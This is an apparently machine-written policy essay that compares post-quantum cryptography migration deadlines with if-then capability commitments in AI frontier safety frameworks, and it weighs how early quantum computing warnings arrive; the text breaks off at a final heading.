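The NCSC's migration dates are guidance, not law. techUK's *National Cyber Security publishes timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* (2025) calls them "indicative timelines" and notes that a few less common technologies may be difficult to migrate by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* says the guidance is mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. The NCSC expects many smaller businesses to get post-quantum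 cryptography from their suppliers through normal upgrades.

| Schedule | Dates | Scope | Legal force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-10 (2022) | Yearly inventories from 2023; as much risk reduction as feasible by 2035 | US federal agencies | Presidential directive, dependent on funding; outsiders cannot enforce it in court | None stated |
| CNSA 2.0 (2022, default dates added in 2025) | New purchases from January 2027; unsupported equipment out by end of 2030; mandatory use by end of 2031 | US national security systems, and so their suppliers | Binding on agencies through CNSSP 15 | Suppliers lose sales; system owners need a waiver |
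| NCSC milestones (2025) | Plan by 2028; priority upgrades by 2031; everything by 2035 | UK organisations, mainly large ones | Guidance | None |
| NIST IR 8547 (final 2026) | Deprecated after 2030; disallowed after 2035 | Federal agencies, and anyone else who follows NIST's standards | A transition plan; OMB directs agencies to align with it | No fine; the system no longer meets NIST's standards |

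None of these schedules includes a fine for missing its dates. CNSA 2.0 has the most direct sanction, because a router maker without the new algorithms loses a customer in January 2027. IR 8547 has some force because OMB memorandum M-26-15 directs agencies to align their migration plans with it and sets 2035 as the date for full migration, according to Encryption Consulting.

### Choosing a date by how long the work takes

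One way to choose a deadline is to estimate how quickly people can do the work, as the NCSC did. Its technical director for cryptography, Jeremy Bradley, argued that although the arrival date of a CRQC is uncertain, the standards and working implementations clearly exist. In PQShield's *NCSC proposes its PQC transition timeline to UK policy makers*, he describes the migration as a large technology change programme, which most organisations have some experience of running.

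The NCSC's ten-year schedule allows three years for finding the cryptography and planning the migration, three for the most urgent upgrades, and four for the rest. A shorter schedule would have its own dangers. In *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, the agency says that starting early reduces the risk of rushed installation and the resulting security gaps. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the migration "decade-long" and "national-scale" in a speech previewed in Wired-Gov's *Preparing for post-quantum threat will make "fixing the Millennium Bug look easy"*.

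A 2035 deadline assumes that the largest migration so far will go about as fast as the quickest earlier ones. In the 2024 draft of IR 8547, Moody and colleagues wrote that going from a new cryptographic standard to its full use in working systems has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Companies must build the algorithm into their products, and then customers must buy those products and integrate them with their other systems. At that pace, counting from August 2024, the migration would finish between 2034 and 2044.

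An organisation can estimate when it will finish migrating by finding the part that will take longest. Suppose a hospital can update its web servers in a year, but its scanners last twelve years and their cryptography can't be updated. If the first scanners with PQC go on sale in 2028 and the hospital replaces each old scanner only when it wears out, it will replace the last one in 2040. To finish by 2035, it must retire some scanners early or put them behind a gateway that encrypts their traffic.

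### Choosing a date by how much risk is acceptable

The other method starts from the threat. Thom Wiggers's definition of an organisation's own "Q-Day", the date when the risk of a CRQC exceeds the risk it will accept, becomes a calculation once there is a forecast. The curves that Shaw fitted to the high and low ends of the expert survey give these finishing dates, counting from the end of 2026:

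| Acceptable chance that a CRQC arrives first | Finish by, on the high estimates | Finish by, on the low estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10% | 2029 | 2032 |
| 25% | 2032 | 2036 |

The first row is the least reliable, because the curves are a poor guide to the next year or two. Even so, the choice of acceptable risk affects the dates as much as the disagreement between the estimates does. These dates are for signatures. For key agreement, the deadline is earlier by the length of time the secrets must last, so an organisation that accepts a 10% risk and has secrets that must last five years should have finished migrating between 2024 and 2027.

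On the same curves, a migration that finishes at the end of 2035 leaves a 24% to 44% chance that a CRQC arrives first. Finishing at the end of 2030 lowers that chance to between 6% and 17%.

Valsorda's test, whether anyone can rule out a CRQC by 2030, is a version of this method with a very low tolerance for risk. He adds that the most likely outcome does not matter, because even if a CRQC will probably never appear in our lifetimes, users expect much better than even odds of being safe. The argument is strongest for someone like Valsorda, who maintains software for many people who have no say in the risk. A company protecting only its own short-lived data could reasonably accept a higher risk.

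One organisation may also need several dates. Wiggers, writing for PQShield, reports an observation by the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg that the cost of the first CRQC will affect what its owner attacks. The owner of a slow, expensive machine will use it on keys that expose many victims at once, such as those that certify websites or sign software updates, while a fast, cheap machine would make it practical to decrypt large amounts of stored traffic. A company that signs updates for millions of phones should therefore replace its signing keys well before it replaces the certificates on its office printers.

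The risk method can give a date too early for the work to be finished. Valsorda had been drafting an article arguing that engineers should deploy post-quantum key exchange at once but take time to redesign their protocols for the larger new signatures. He abandoned it after concluding that the work had to finish by 2029 instead of 2035, which left no time for the redesign. He now wants engineers to fit large signatures into places built for small ones. Even that was not an option for some security hardware. He had seen no progress from its makers, so he accepted that it might not be ready and planned to rely on it much less.

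A planner should therefore work out both when the migration can finish and when the risk becomes unacceptable. If the migration can finish first, there is some slack. If not, the planner can spend more, do the work less thoroughly, stop depending on the slowest systems, or knowingly accept the extra risk. Readers can't see that choice if the planner publishes only the date by which the migration can finish.

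### How a deadline becomes a forecast

A date chosen by the first method contains no information about when a CRQC will arrive. The public text of NSM-10 gives no estimate of that, although there is also a classified annex. Bradley deliberately kept the question out of the NCSC's planning. If the NCSC had thought the work would take fifteen years, it would have chosen 2040, even if it expected the same progress in quantum computing.

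Readers can easily mistake the 2035 date in the government schedules for a forecast of when a CRQC will arrive. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a working assumption, common until recently, that a CRQC would be available by 2035. The experts in the 2024 survey did not think that likely. Some people may have chosen 2035 as a deliberately cautious assumption, but others may have taken it from the schedules, thinking that governments expected the machine by then.

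Deadlines based on risk are easily misread in the same way. Headline writers took Google's and Cloudflare's 2029 targets to mean that Q-Day would arrive in 2029, although neither company had published the probability behind its decision. Wiggers notes that this probability could have been 1% or 10%.

A goal can also turn into a requirement as people repeat it. PQShield's chief executive, Ali El Kaafarani, referred to a "US hardstop" of 2035 for every product and service in the cybersecurity supply chain, in a comment that SemiWiki published. NSM-10 contains no such rule. PQShield sells PQC products, so a hard stop would be good for its business.

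These misreadings lead to bad decisions. A manager who takes 2035 as the arrival date may think that traffic is safe until then, although adversaries can already record it. Another manager, who doubts that a CRQC will exist before 2050, may dismiss the deadline as a wrong prediction. A schedule could prevent both mistakes by stating, beside the date, how long the work should take and how likely a CRQC is to arrive before it is finished. If new research raised that likelihood, readers could see that the deadline had become riskier even though the work would take just as long.

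### What a fixed date makes easier

A date lets people budget. When the NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in 2022, the standards were unfinished and the agency did not want anyone to install the algorithms on working networks. It published the requirements anyway so that people could "plan and budget" for the transition. An agency that knows its routers must comply by the end of 2030 can request the money over several years. If the requirement took effect only when somebody demonstrated a large quantum computer, the agency would have to find the whole sum at once, and it could not tell a finance committee which year's budget should include it. In *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), NIST's Dustin Moody similarly says that knowing when NIST will disallow an algorithm, or allow it only at the user's own risk, helps an organisation plan.

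Dates also help suppliers coordinate. A bank cannot use PQC in its payment terminals until a manufacturer sells suitable ones, and the manufacturer may need a new chip first. Each company risks wasting money if it moves before the others. A shared date gives the chip maker a reason to expect orders from the manufacturer, and the manufacturer a reason to expect them from the bank. El Kaafarani reported in 2025 that chip and equipment makers had already begun carrying out their own plans. The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) suggests that the effect reaches companies that no schedule binds, because a firm that sells to the US government will often sell the same product to everyone else. Several governments have also chosen similar dates. Coker lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK.

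A purchasing rule can make the change much cheaper if it starts early enough. Suppose an agency's routers last eight years, it buys the same number every year, and software updates cannot add the new algorithms to the old models. If every router bought from January 2027 supports PQC, the last old one will wear out at the end of 2034, but CNSA 2.0 requires the old routers to be gone by the end of 2030. Those bought between 2023 and 2026, half of the stock when the rule starts, will then have an average of two years of life left, so discarding them wastes about an eighth of what the agency paid for the whole stock. To avoid any waste, the rule would have had to start at the beginning of 2023, eight years before the phase-out and before the standards were finished.

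Finally, a fixed date does not depend on anyone detecting the threat. The first country to build a CRQC would have good reason to keep it secret, since its targets would change their encryption if they knew. Research toward one is also becoming less visible. When Google found a more efficient way to attack elliptic curves in 2026, it published a mathematical proof that the method existed but withheld the method. Wiggers takes this as a sign that future progress may come without an announcement. An agency with a 2030 deadline must finish migrating by then whether or not it hears of a CRQC. An inspector can check its progress by connecting to its servers and seeing which algorithms they accept.

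## Writing a trigger: if-then commitments for AI

A deadline needs only a task and a date, but whoever writes a capability trigger must also decide which capability matters, how to test for it, how early to act, who judges the results, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment works through these questions using the example of a model that advises on chemical or biological weapons.

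### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's tripwire capability is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests assuming that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and counting anything above roughly 10% as a substantial chance. Without such figures, a developer could always argue that its model doesn't help enough to count.

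Nobody can run the real experiment, so the commitment also needs a more practical test. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests working backwards from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then look for tests of the required skills that are easier to run. If a model cannot tell from a photograph what has gone wrong with an amateur's experiment, it would probably fail the limit eval, so testers don't need to run the full eval.

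A model that passes the limit eval might still be of little use to a real attacker, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the tripwire capability, and act accordingly. This puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), when it replaced its list of fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

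Developers test at intervals, so a model could cross the threshold between two tests. A safety margin, or buffer, reduces this risk by requiring action before the model reaches the threshold. Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic tested its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and it aimed to set the tests to trigger at a sixth of the level it was worried about. In the worst case, a model just below the test line would grow fourfold before the next test, still leaving a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to show how large the buffer should be.

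The "then" part of Karnofsky's example has two requirements. An attacker could ask the model for help, so the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice. An attacker could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and undo its training to refuse, so the developer must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that publishes its weights can't meet either requirement, although Karnofsky leaves open whether the danger would justify giving up the benefits of open models.

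To check the first requirement, a red team attacks the system to try to extract the advice, and approves the safeguards only if the attack fails. Security is harder to check, because a single weakness can defeat the other protections. Many companies use a scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 should keep out hacking groups without state backing, and the higher levels are meant to defend against states.

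Under Karnofsky's commitment, if the developer cannot meet both requirements, it may not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. A company is unlikely to spend heavily on training a model that it must then delete, so in practice it would have to pause development when the warning signs appeared, before it had built a model with the tripwire capability.

Somebody must also decide whether a model has reached the tripwire and whether the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky expected companies to make these judgements at first, overseen by their boards and outside auditors, but he thought the system would eventually need regulation to back it. A calendar mandate with a date such as 31 December 2030 doesn't require anyone to judge whether its condition has been met.

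### Why wait for evidence?

Karnofsky prefers a trigger to having a government demand the same safeguards for every large model now. His main reason is that restricting a model that could not help anyone build a weapon delays useful work without making anybody safer.

The safeguards can require considerable resources at both small and large companies. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls hearing that a company with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put all of them to work on security. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs.

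Karnofsky wants developers to adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as the risk seems at all plausible. He reserves if-then commitments for measures that are expensive or need long preparation, such as security against determined thieves.

Karnofsky's trigger fixes when the safeguards must be in place, not when work on them begins. That is why he can recommend triggers for slow work, even though they did worst there in the earlier comparison of plans. A company that expects the tripwire capability in three years can count back from that date and start hiring now. Painter says this happens in practice. Once managers see that missing safeguards could delay their next model, they put more people and money into security than they otherwise would.

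That only works if the company makes an honest forecast and acts on it. A company that expects the capability in ten years will hire too late if it comes in two, even if it intends to keep its promise. An if-then commitment for slow work therefore depends on a forecast of the arrival date, as Mosca's inequality does, though the company is at least forecasting something it is building itself.

Karnofsky also limits triggers to threats that could do enormous damage. He looks for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion, even after society has responded. Fraud is a poor candidate, because banks would notice the early cases and improve their defences. A released pathogen might leave no time to notice and adapt. Harm that builds up through many small incidents is also better handled by watching for it and responding.

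### Where the idea came from

METR worked out the basic proposal in early 2023 with Karnofsky as a collaborator and advisers including the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They proposed that a developer say in advance which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, and stop if it reached them before it was ready. METR called such a document a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. These documents are now commonly called frontier safety frameworks.

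The phrase "if-then commitments" comes from a 2024 article in *Science* by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They urged the major AI companies to state promptly which safety measures they would take if their models showed specified "red-line" capabilities. They meant these commitments to cover the time until governments finished writing regulations.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. By February 2025 as many as 20 companies had signed, according to Painter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for three laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European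 Union's AI Act.

### Three frameworks on one capability

The companies that made the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds, but each chooses its own. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. They differ most on what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using its thresholds in September. The comparison uses Google DeepMind's 2024 wording, as quoted in Karnofsky's primer. Google has since revised its framework, so its present commitments are in the newer text.

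| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2024 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A non-expert |
| What the model helps them do | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Develop known biological threats |
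| Required safeguards | Protections at least as strong as those already in place | "High" standard of security, plus "High" protection against misuse before outside release | Google chooses them case by case |
| If they are not ready | No promise to pause for this capability alone | No outside release; development stops only at a higher threshold | Pause, or take extra measures such as more precise tests |

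None of the three companies' thresholds includes a number like Karnofsky's 10%. OpenAI's requires "meaningful" help, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's require the model to help "significantly". The thresholds also differ in how much they assume the person being helped already knows. If a model could coach a biology graduate through making a weapon, but not a history graduate, it would cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but not Karnofsky's, because his amateur has been to college but hasn't necessarily studied science. On this point, the two companies' triggers should go off earlier than his.

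OpenAI also compares the help a model gives with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If the company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, then once several models could coach an amateur, the next one would add little and might never cross the threshold. With a fixed baseline, weak safeguards at one company do not raise the threshold for the others.

Anthropic describes its safeguards in the most detail. It promises to keep filters that screen conversations for dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, payments to people who report ways around them, and various security measures. OpenAI requires a "High" standard but offers its examples of suitable safeguards as illustrations rather than a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards give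 no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because a promise to reduce a risk "sufficiently" lets the company decide later what is sufficient.

Anthropic's policy has two columns, one for what the company will do itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The columns nearly match for models that could help amateurs make known weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. They differ for more capable models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design a new weapon. For these, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly RAND's level 4, but it promises only to apply protections as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

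The policies are weakest on pausing. Anthropic's firm promises to delay development cover only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The promises apply only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. A model that could help an amateur build a weapon but could not automate AI research would not trigger either promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its 2025 policy went further, publicly committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

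OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at a second threshold, called Critical. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without similar protection. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

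Google DeepMind's 2024 wording lets the company choose between a pause and "additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. The company could therefore respond to an alarming result by testing again. This may be reasonable when the first test was crude, but a positive test doesn't automatically lead to a pause.

At the two companies with the more detailed rules, managers make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.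 So the people who decide whether a trigger has been met also run a business that would lose money if it had.

### What the developer controls

Even so, an AI developer builds the capability it fears, so unlike anyone defending encryption, it can respond to a warning by building no more of it. The "then" in its commitment can be to stop, which needs very little lead time. In November 2026, OpenAI described a system that halts the output of models used in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

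Suppose warnings of a dangerous AI capability last three months on average and vary as they did in the earlier comparison of plans. Safeguards that take six months would be late about 86% of the time. Stopping, if it takes a day, would be late about 1% of the time.

Stopping also gives the developer time to finish the slower safeguards. If they take six months and the warning comes two months ahead, the developer can pause for the remaining four, accepting a delay instead of exposure to the danger. A bank that hears of a CRQC two months ahead cannot avoid the danger by pausing. It could stop sending confidential data, which would mean closing most of its online business, but it could not stop the machine's owner or recover traffic that others had already copied.

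In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on security, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could go on if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A six-week pause is long enough to finish security work that is nearly done, but too short to build a new kind of security.

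The argument from control has two weaknesses. First, each developer controls only its own models, but the public is in danger from the first badly protected model with the tripwire capability, whoever builds it. If five companies are close to the capability and one stops, the arrival date may hardly change. For the public, the problem then looks much more like encryption, where the careful party cannot hold back the threat.

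Painter thinks it very likely that developers will feel pressure to break their own limits because a rival is breaking them. METR included an escape clause for this from the start. A company that had tried everything else could continue, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and press for limits on every developer, including itself. Painter reasons that governments may know what to do if several companies all admit that they are breaking limits they would rather keep. It would be worse for a company to break its limits while pretending that it has the risk under control.

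The companies now make a similar point about their own policies. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but calls for legislation to slow the most advanced work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action by the leading companies, alongside government intervention. Both companies would gain from a rule that also bound their competitors, but that does not make them wrong. Developers' control over the arrival date is much more useful if they all have to use it together.

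The second weakness is that a company that stops after training a dangerous model still has the weights, which someone could steal and use. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service is much harder than keeping out criminals, and Painter notes that experts disagree about whether a company could do it at all, or for how long. He does not estimate how many years it would take to build such security. Karnofsky says only that strong security could need a great deal of planning and preparation. Anthropic's plans include "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

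Suppose such security takes three years to build and the company has three months' warning. It would have to pause for two years and nine months, and few companies would do that while their rivals released new models. So pausing is most useful when little work remains. Protection against state theft is more like the migration to PQC, and developers need to start it well before any test shows they need it.

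### Racing to the brink

A trigger permits everything below the threshold, and critics can fairly say that this invites companies to race up to it. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that, if all went well, it would train models that "just barely pass the test" and then pause unless its safeguards were ready. A company that has gone as far as its buffer allows has little room for error if the tests miss something or users later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Karnofsky accepts that the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

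The usual reply is that restrictions set before there is evidence are burdensome and add little safety. If the tripwire capability is four model generations away, strict safeguards on the next three protect nobody. A fixed date has the same problem, because officials would have to guess which generation will be dangerous.

This reply is stronger for some restrictions than for others. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a company's safeguards cost $100 million a year. If the safeguards would prevent the catastrophe, they are worth having once its yearly probability without them exceeds 0.1%. For a ban on development that cost society $50 billion a year, the probability would have to exceed 50%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why uncertainty about the arrival date is a much better argument against an early ban than against early safeguards.

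The reply has also weakened with time. In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to the tripwires. By September 2026, OpenAI had judged that one of its models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When models are that close to the thresholds, early safeguards are less likely to be wasted, and a small buffer is more dangerous.

OpenAI has since proposed a stricter default for training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published that same month, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) before they continue it. Developers would then have to justify continuing, rather than carry on until a trigger gives them a reason to stop. OpenAI would like the documents to become full safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers make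 for aircraft and nuclear plants, but it admits that these are hard to make rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complexity.

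## Testing whether a warning will come early enough

A capability trigger needs a signal that the people who must act will see while there is still time to finish the work. The signal should also be clear enough that people who would rather not pay for the work find it hard to argue that nothing has happened. Several signals a planner might choose fail one of these tests, including the most obvious one for encryption.

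### Factoring records

That signal is the largest number a quantum computer has factored. A government could promise to start migrating as soon as a quantum computer factors a 64-bit number, and anyone could check the claim by multiplying the factors. But the record has hardly moved since 2001, when a group at IBM used Shor's method to factor 15. *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (2025), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, gives 35 as the largest number a quantum computer has legitimately factored.

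Researchers have announced quantum factorisations of much larger numbers, but Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, argue that these results relied on tricks. They matched the published records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. One trick is to pick a number whose two prime factors are almost equal, such as 10,403. Its square root is just under 102, and 102 squared is 10,404, which is 1 more than the number, so the factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, or 101 and 103. The same shortcut works on a number with hundreds of digits if its factors are close enough together, so software that generates real RSA keys keeps them far apart. Another trick is to have an ordinary computer turn the problem into a much easier one and give only that to the quantum device.

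Even without these tricks, factoring small numbers is a poor test because random guessing can succeed. A reader in sebgan's 2025 forum thread about the paper recalled a spoof by Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who studies quantum attacks. Gidney "factored" every odd composite number up to 255 using quantum circuits whose output was essentially noise, and a random number generator did just as well.

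Gutmann and Neuhaus have a good case against the quantum factoring records. But the long time it took to get from factoring 15 to factoring 35 doesn't show that real keys will be safe for decades. Error correction makes it unlikely that quantum computers will improve steadily, factoring ten-digit numbers many years before 600-digit ones.

The physical qubits in good machines go wrong about once in every 1,000 operations. At that rate, a calculation with 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and one with 10,000 has about one chance in 22,000. Breaking a real key takes tens of millions of operations. Error correction spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones, so that the machine can find and repair errors during the calculation. Adding physical qubits quickly makes the logical qubit more reliable, but only if the physical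 error rate is below a certain threshold, because above it the extra qubits add errors faster than the machine can repair them. A machine can hardly run Shor's method without good error correction, but once it has that, it can attack larger numbers mostly by adding more of the same parts.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist, has compared asking for a modest factoring result with asking Manhattan Project physicists for a small nuclear explosion in 1943. They could not start with a small explosion and work up, because a chain reaction dies out unless it has enough material to sustain it. An observer in 1943 would have learned more from the plants being built to enrich uranium.

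Google's 2026 paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument about a proposed series of test problems, which runs from 6-bit elliptic-curve keys up to the 256-bit keys in real use. If the builders of a quantum computer have already solved their scaling problems, they could break a 256-bit key soon after a 32-bit one, even though a 32-bit key is so weak that an ordinary computer can break it in well under a second. Google's circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key, so going from 32 bits to 256 takes only eight times as many, although the circuits must also run for much longer without an error. Google's researchers would therefore treat a public break of a 32-bit key as a possible sign that the migration has already failed.

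A lot depends on that condition. A team that broke a 32-bit key on a single chip, with no way to link chips, might still be years from breaking a 256-bit key. The record would then give useful warning, but outsiders could not tell that from the record alone.

### Estimates of the machine an attacker needs

A better signal is the estimated size of the machine an attack would require. Researchers write out the attack as a circuit, count its logical qubits and operations, and work out how many physical qubits and how much time error correction would add on a particular type of hardware.

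Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced the estimate to under a million. Two papers from the end of March 2026 gave lower figures for 256-bit elliptic curves, one from Google and the other, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the quantum-computing company Oratomic.

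| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked only to its neighbours; 0.1% error rate; 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Superconducting qubits on a flat grid; 0.1% error rate |
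| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 10,000 to 26,000 | About 10 days for the fastest design; roughly 100 times longer for the slowest | Neutral atoms that lasers can move around; 0.1% error rate; 1-millisecond cycle |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Same neutral atoms |

A cycle is one round of checking for errors. Google's running time falls to between 9 and 12 minutes if the attacker does the first half of the calculation in advance, before learning which key to break. Bitcoin takes about that long on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to forge a payment while the real one is still waiting.

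According to the 2025 estimate, breaking RSA requires a machine at most one-twentieth the size of the one in the 2019 estimate, but it may take up to 21 times as long. The 2019 attack would use 160 million qubit-hours, and the 2025 attack at most 168 million. Much of the reduction in size therefore came from spreading the attack over more time. The smaller size still brings the danger closer, because the hard part is building a large machine, and an attacker with a valuable target can wait a week.

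Oratomic's figures are lower mainly because of the hardware. A qubit in a superconducting machine usually interacts only with its neighbours. A neutral-atom machine can move its atoms to connect distant qubits, which allows much more efficient error correction. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) says this takes only three or four physical qubits for each logical one, compared with around a thousand in typical superconducting designs. But atoms are slow to move and read, so Oratomic's fastest design takes 600 to 800 times as long as Google's.

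*How Many Years of Shelf Life Does Your Password Still Have?* plots estimates of the number of qubits needed to break encryption on a single downward line, from about a billion in 2012 to 10,000 in 2026. The line exaggerates the trend because it switches from RSA to elliptic curves, which are easier for a quantum computer to break, and from superconducting qubits to atoms. In a fair comparison, with the same target and hardware, the estimate for RSA-2048 still fell by a factor of at least 20 within six years.

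These papers appeared while factoring records were still tiny, so they give earlier warning than the records do, but they are a poor basis for a fixed threshold. Suppose a ministry had decided in 2019 to start migrating once anyone built a machine with a million physical qubits. That would have looked cautious, since it was a twentieth of the number thought necessary to break RSA-2048. But in Oratomic's design, a machine with 26,000 atoms, far too small to meet the ministry's threshold, could break the elliptic-curve keys in ten days.

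### Hardware milestones

Estimates of what an attacker needs are useful only alongside a measure of what engineers can build. Google's researchers argue that the number of physical qubits, which headlines often report, is a poor guide because progress comes in jumps, when a team gets its error rate below the threshold or learns to link separate modules.

The number of logical qubits is more informative when reported with their error rate. Google's smaller machine would need 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million resource-intensive operations called Toffoli gates. A machine with that many qubits that made one error per million of these operations would make about 90 errors during the attack, which would ruin the result. A milestone should therefore state how many logical qubits worked together and for how many operations.

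By March 2026, experimenters had shown most of the parts Oratomic's design needs, but on different machines. Cain and colleagues list error rates at half the threshold, fault-tolerant processing on up to 500 atoms, and ways to replace atoms that escape during a calculation. Another group had held 6,100 atoms in place without computing with them. Cain and colleagues think these advances are compatible but expect that combining them will take substantial work. Cloudflare recommends watching for the last missing capability of each type of machine.

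The main objection is that nobody has shown such low overheads in practice. *How Many Years of Shelf Life Does Your Password Still Have?* puts the current overhead at roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit and notes that no one has demonstrated one even as low as 100. If the overhead stays near 1,000, Google's 1,200 logical qubits would require over a million physical ones. Demonstrating a few hundred long-lasting logical qubits at ten physical qubits each would answer much of this objection, and would therefore be a far better signal than factoring another small number.

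A planner could also use the ratio of the qubits a design needs to the qubits already demonstrated. For neutral atoms, the smallest published design needs about 20 times as many atoms as the 500 in the largest fault-tolerant experiment. For superconducting qubits, Google's design needs nearly 4,800 times as many as the 105 on its Willow chip. A rule that went off when either ratio fell below, say, 50 would adjust automatically as better algorithms reduced the number of qubits needed. The neutral-atom ratio would already have set it off.

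The ratio can fall quickly because improvements multiply. It falls to an eighth of its value if engineers double the number of working qubits, a new error-correcting code halves the physical qubits needed for each logical one, and a new algorithm halves the number of logical qubits needed. Cloudflare uses this compounding across hardware, error correction and software to explain why sudden leaps can happen even when everyone publishes their results.

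### Progress that nobody announces

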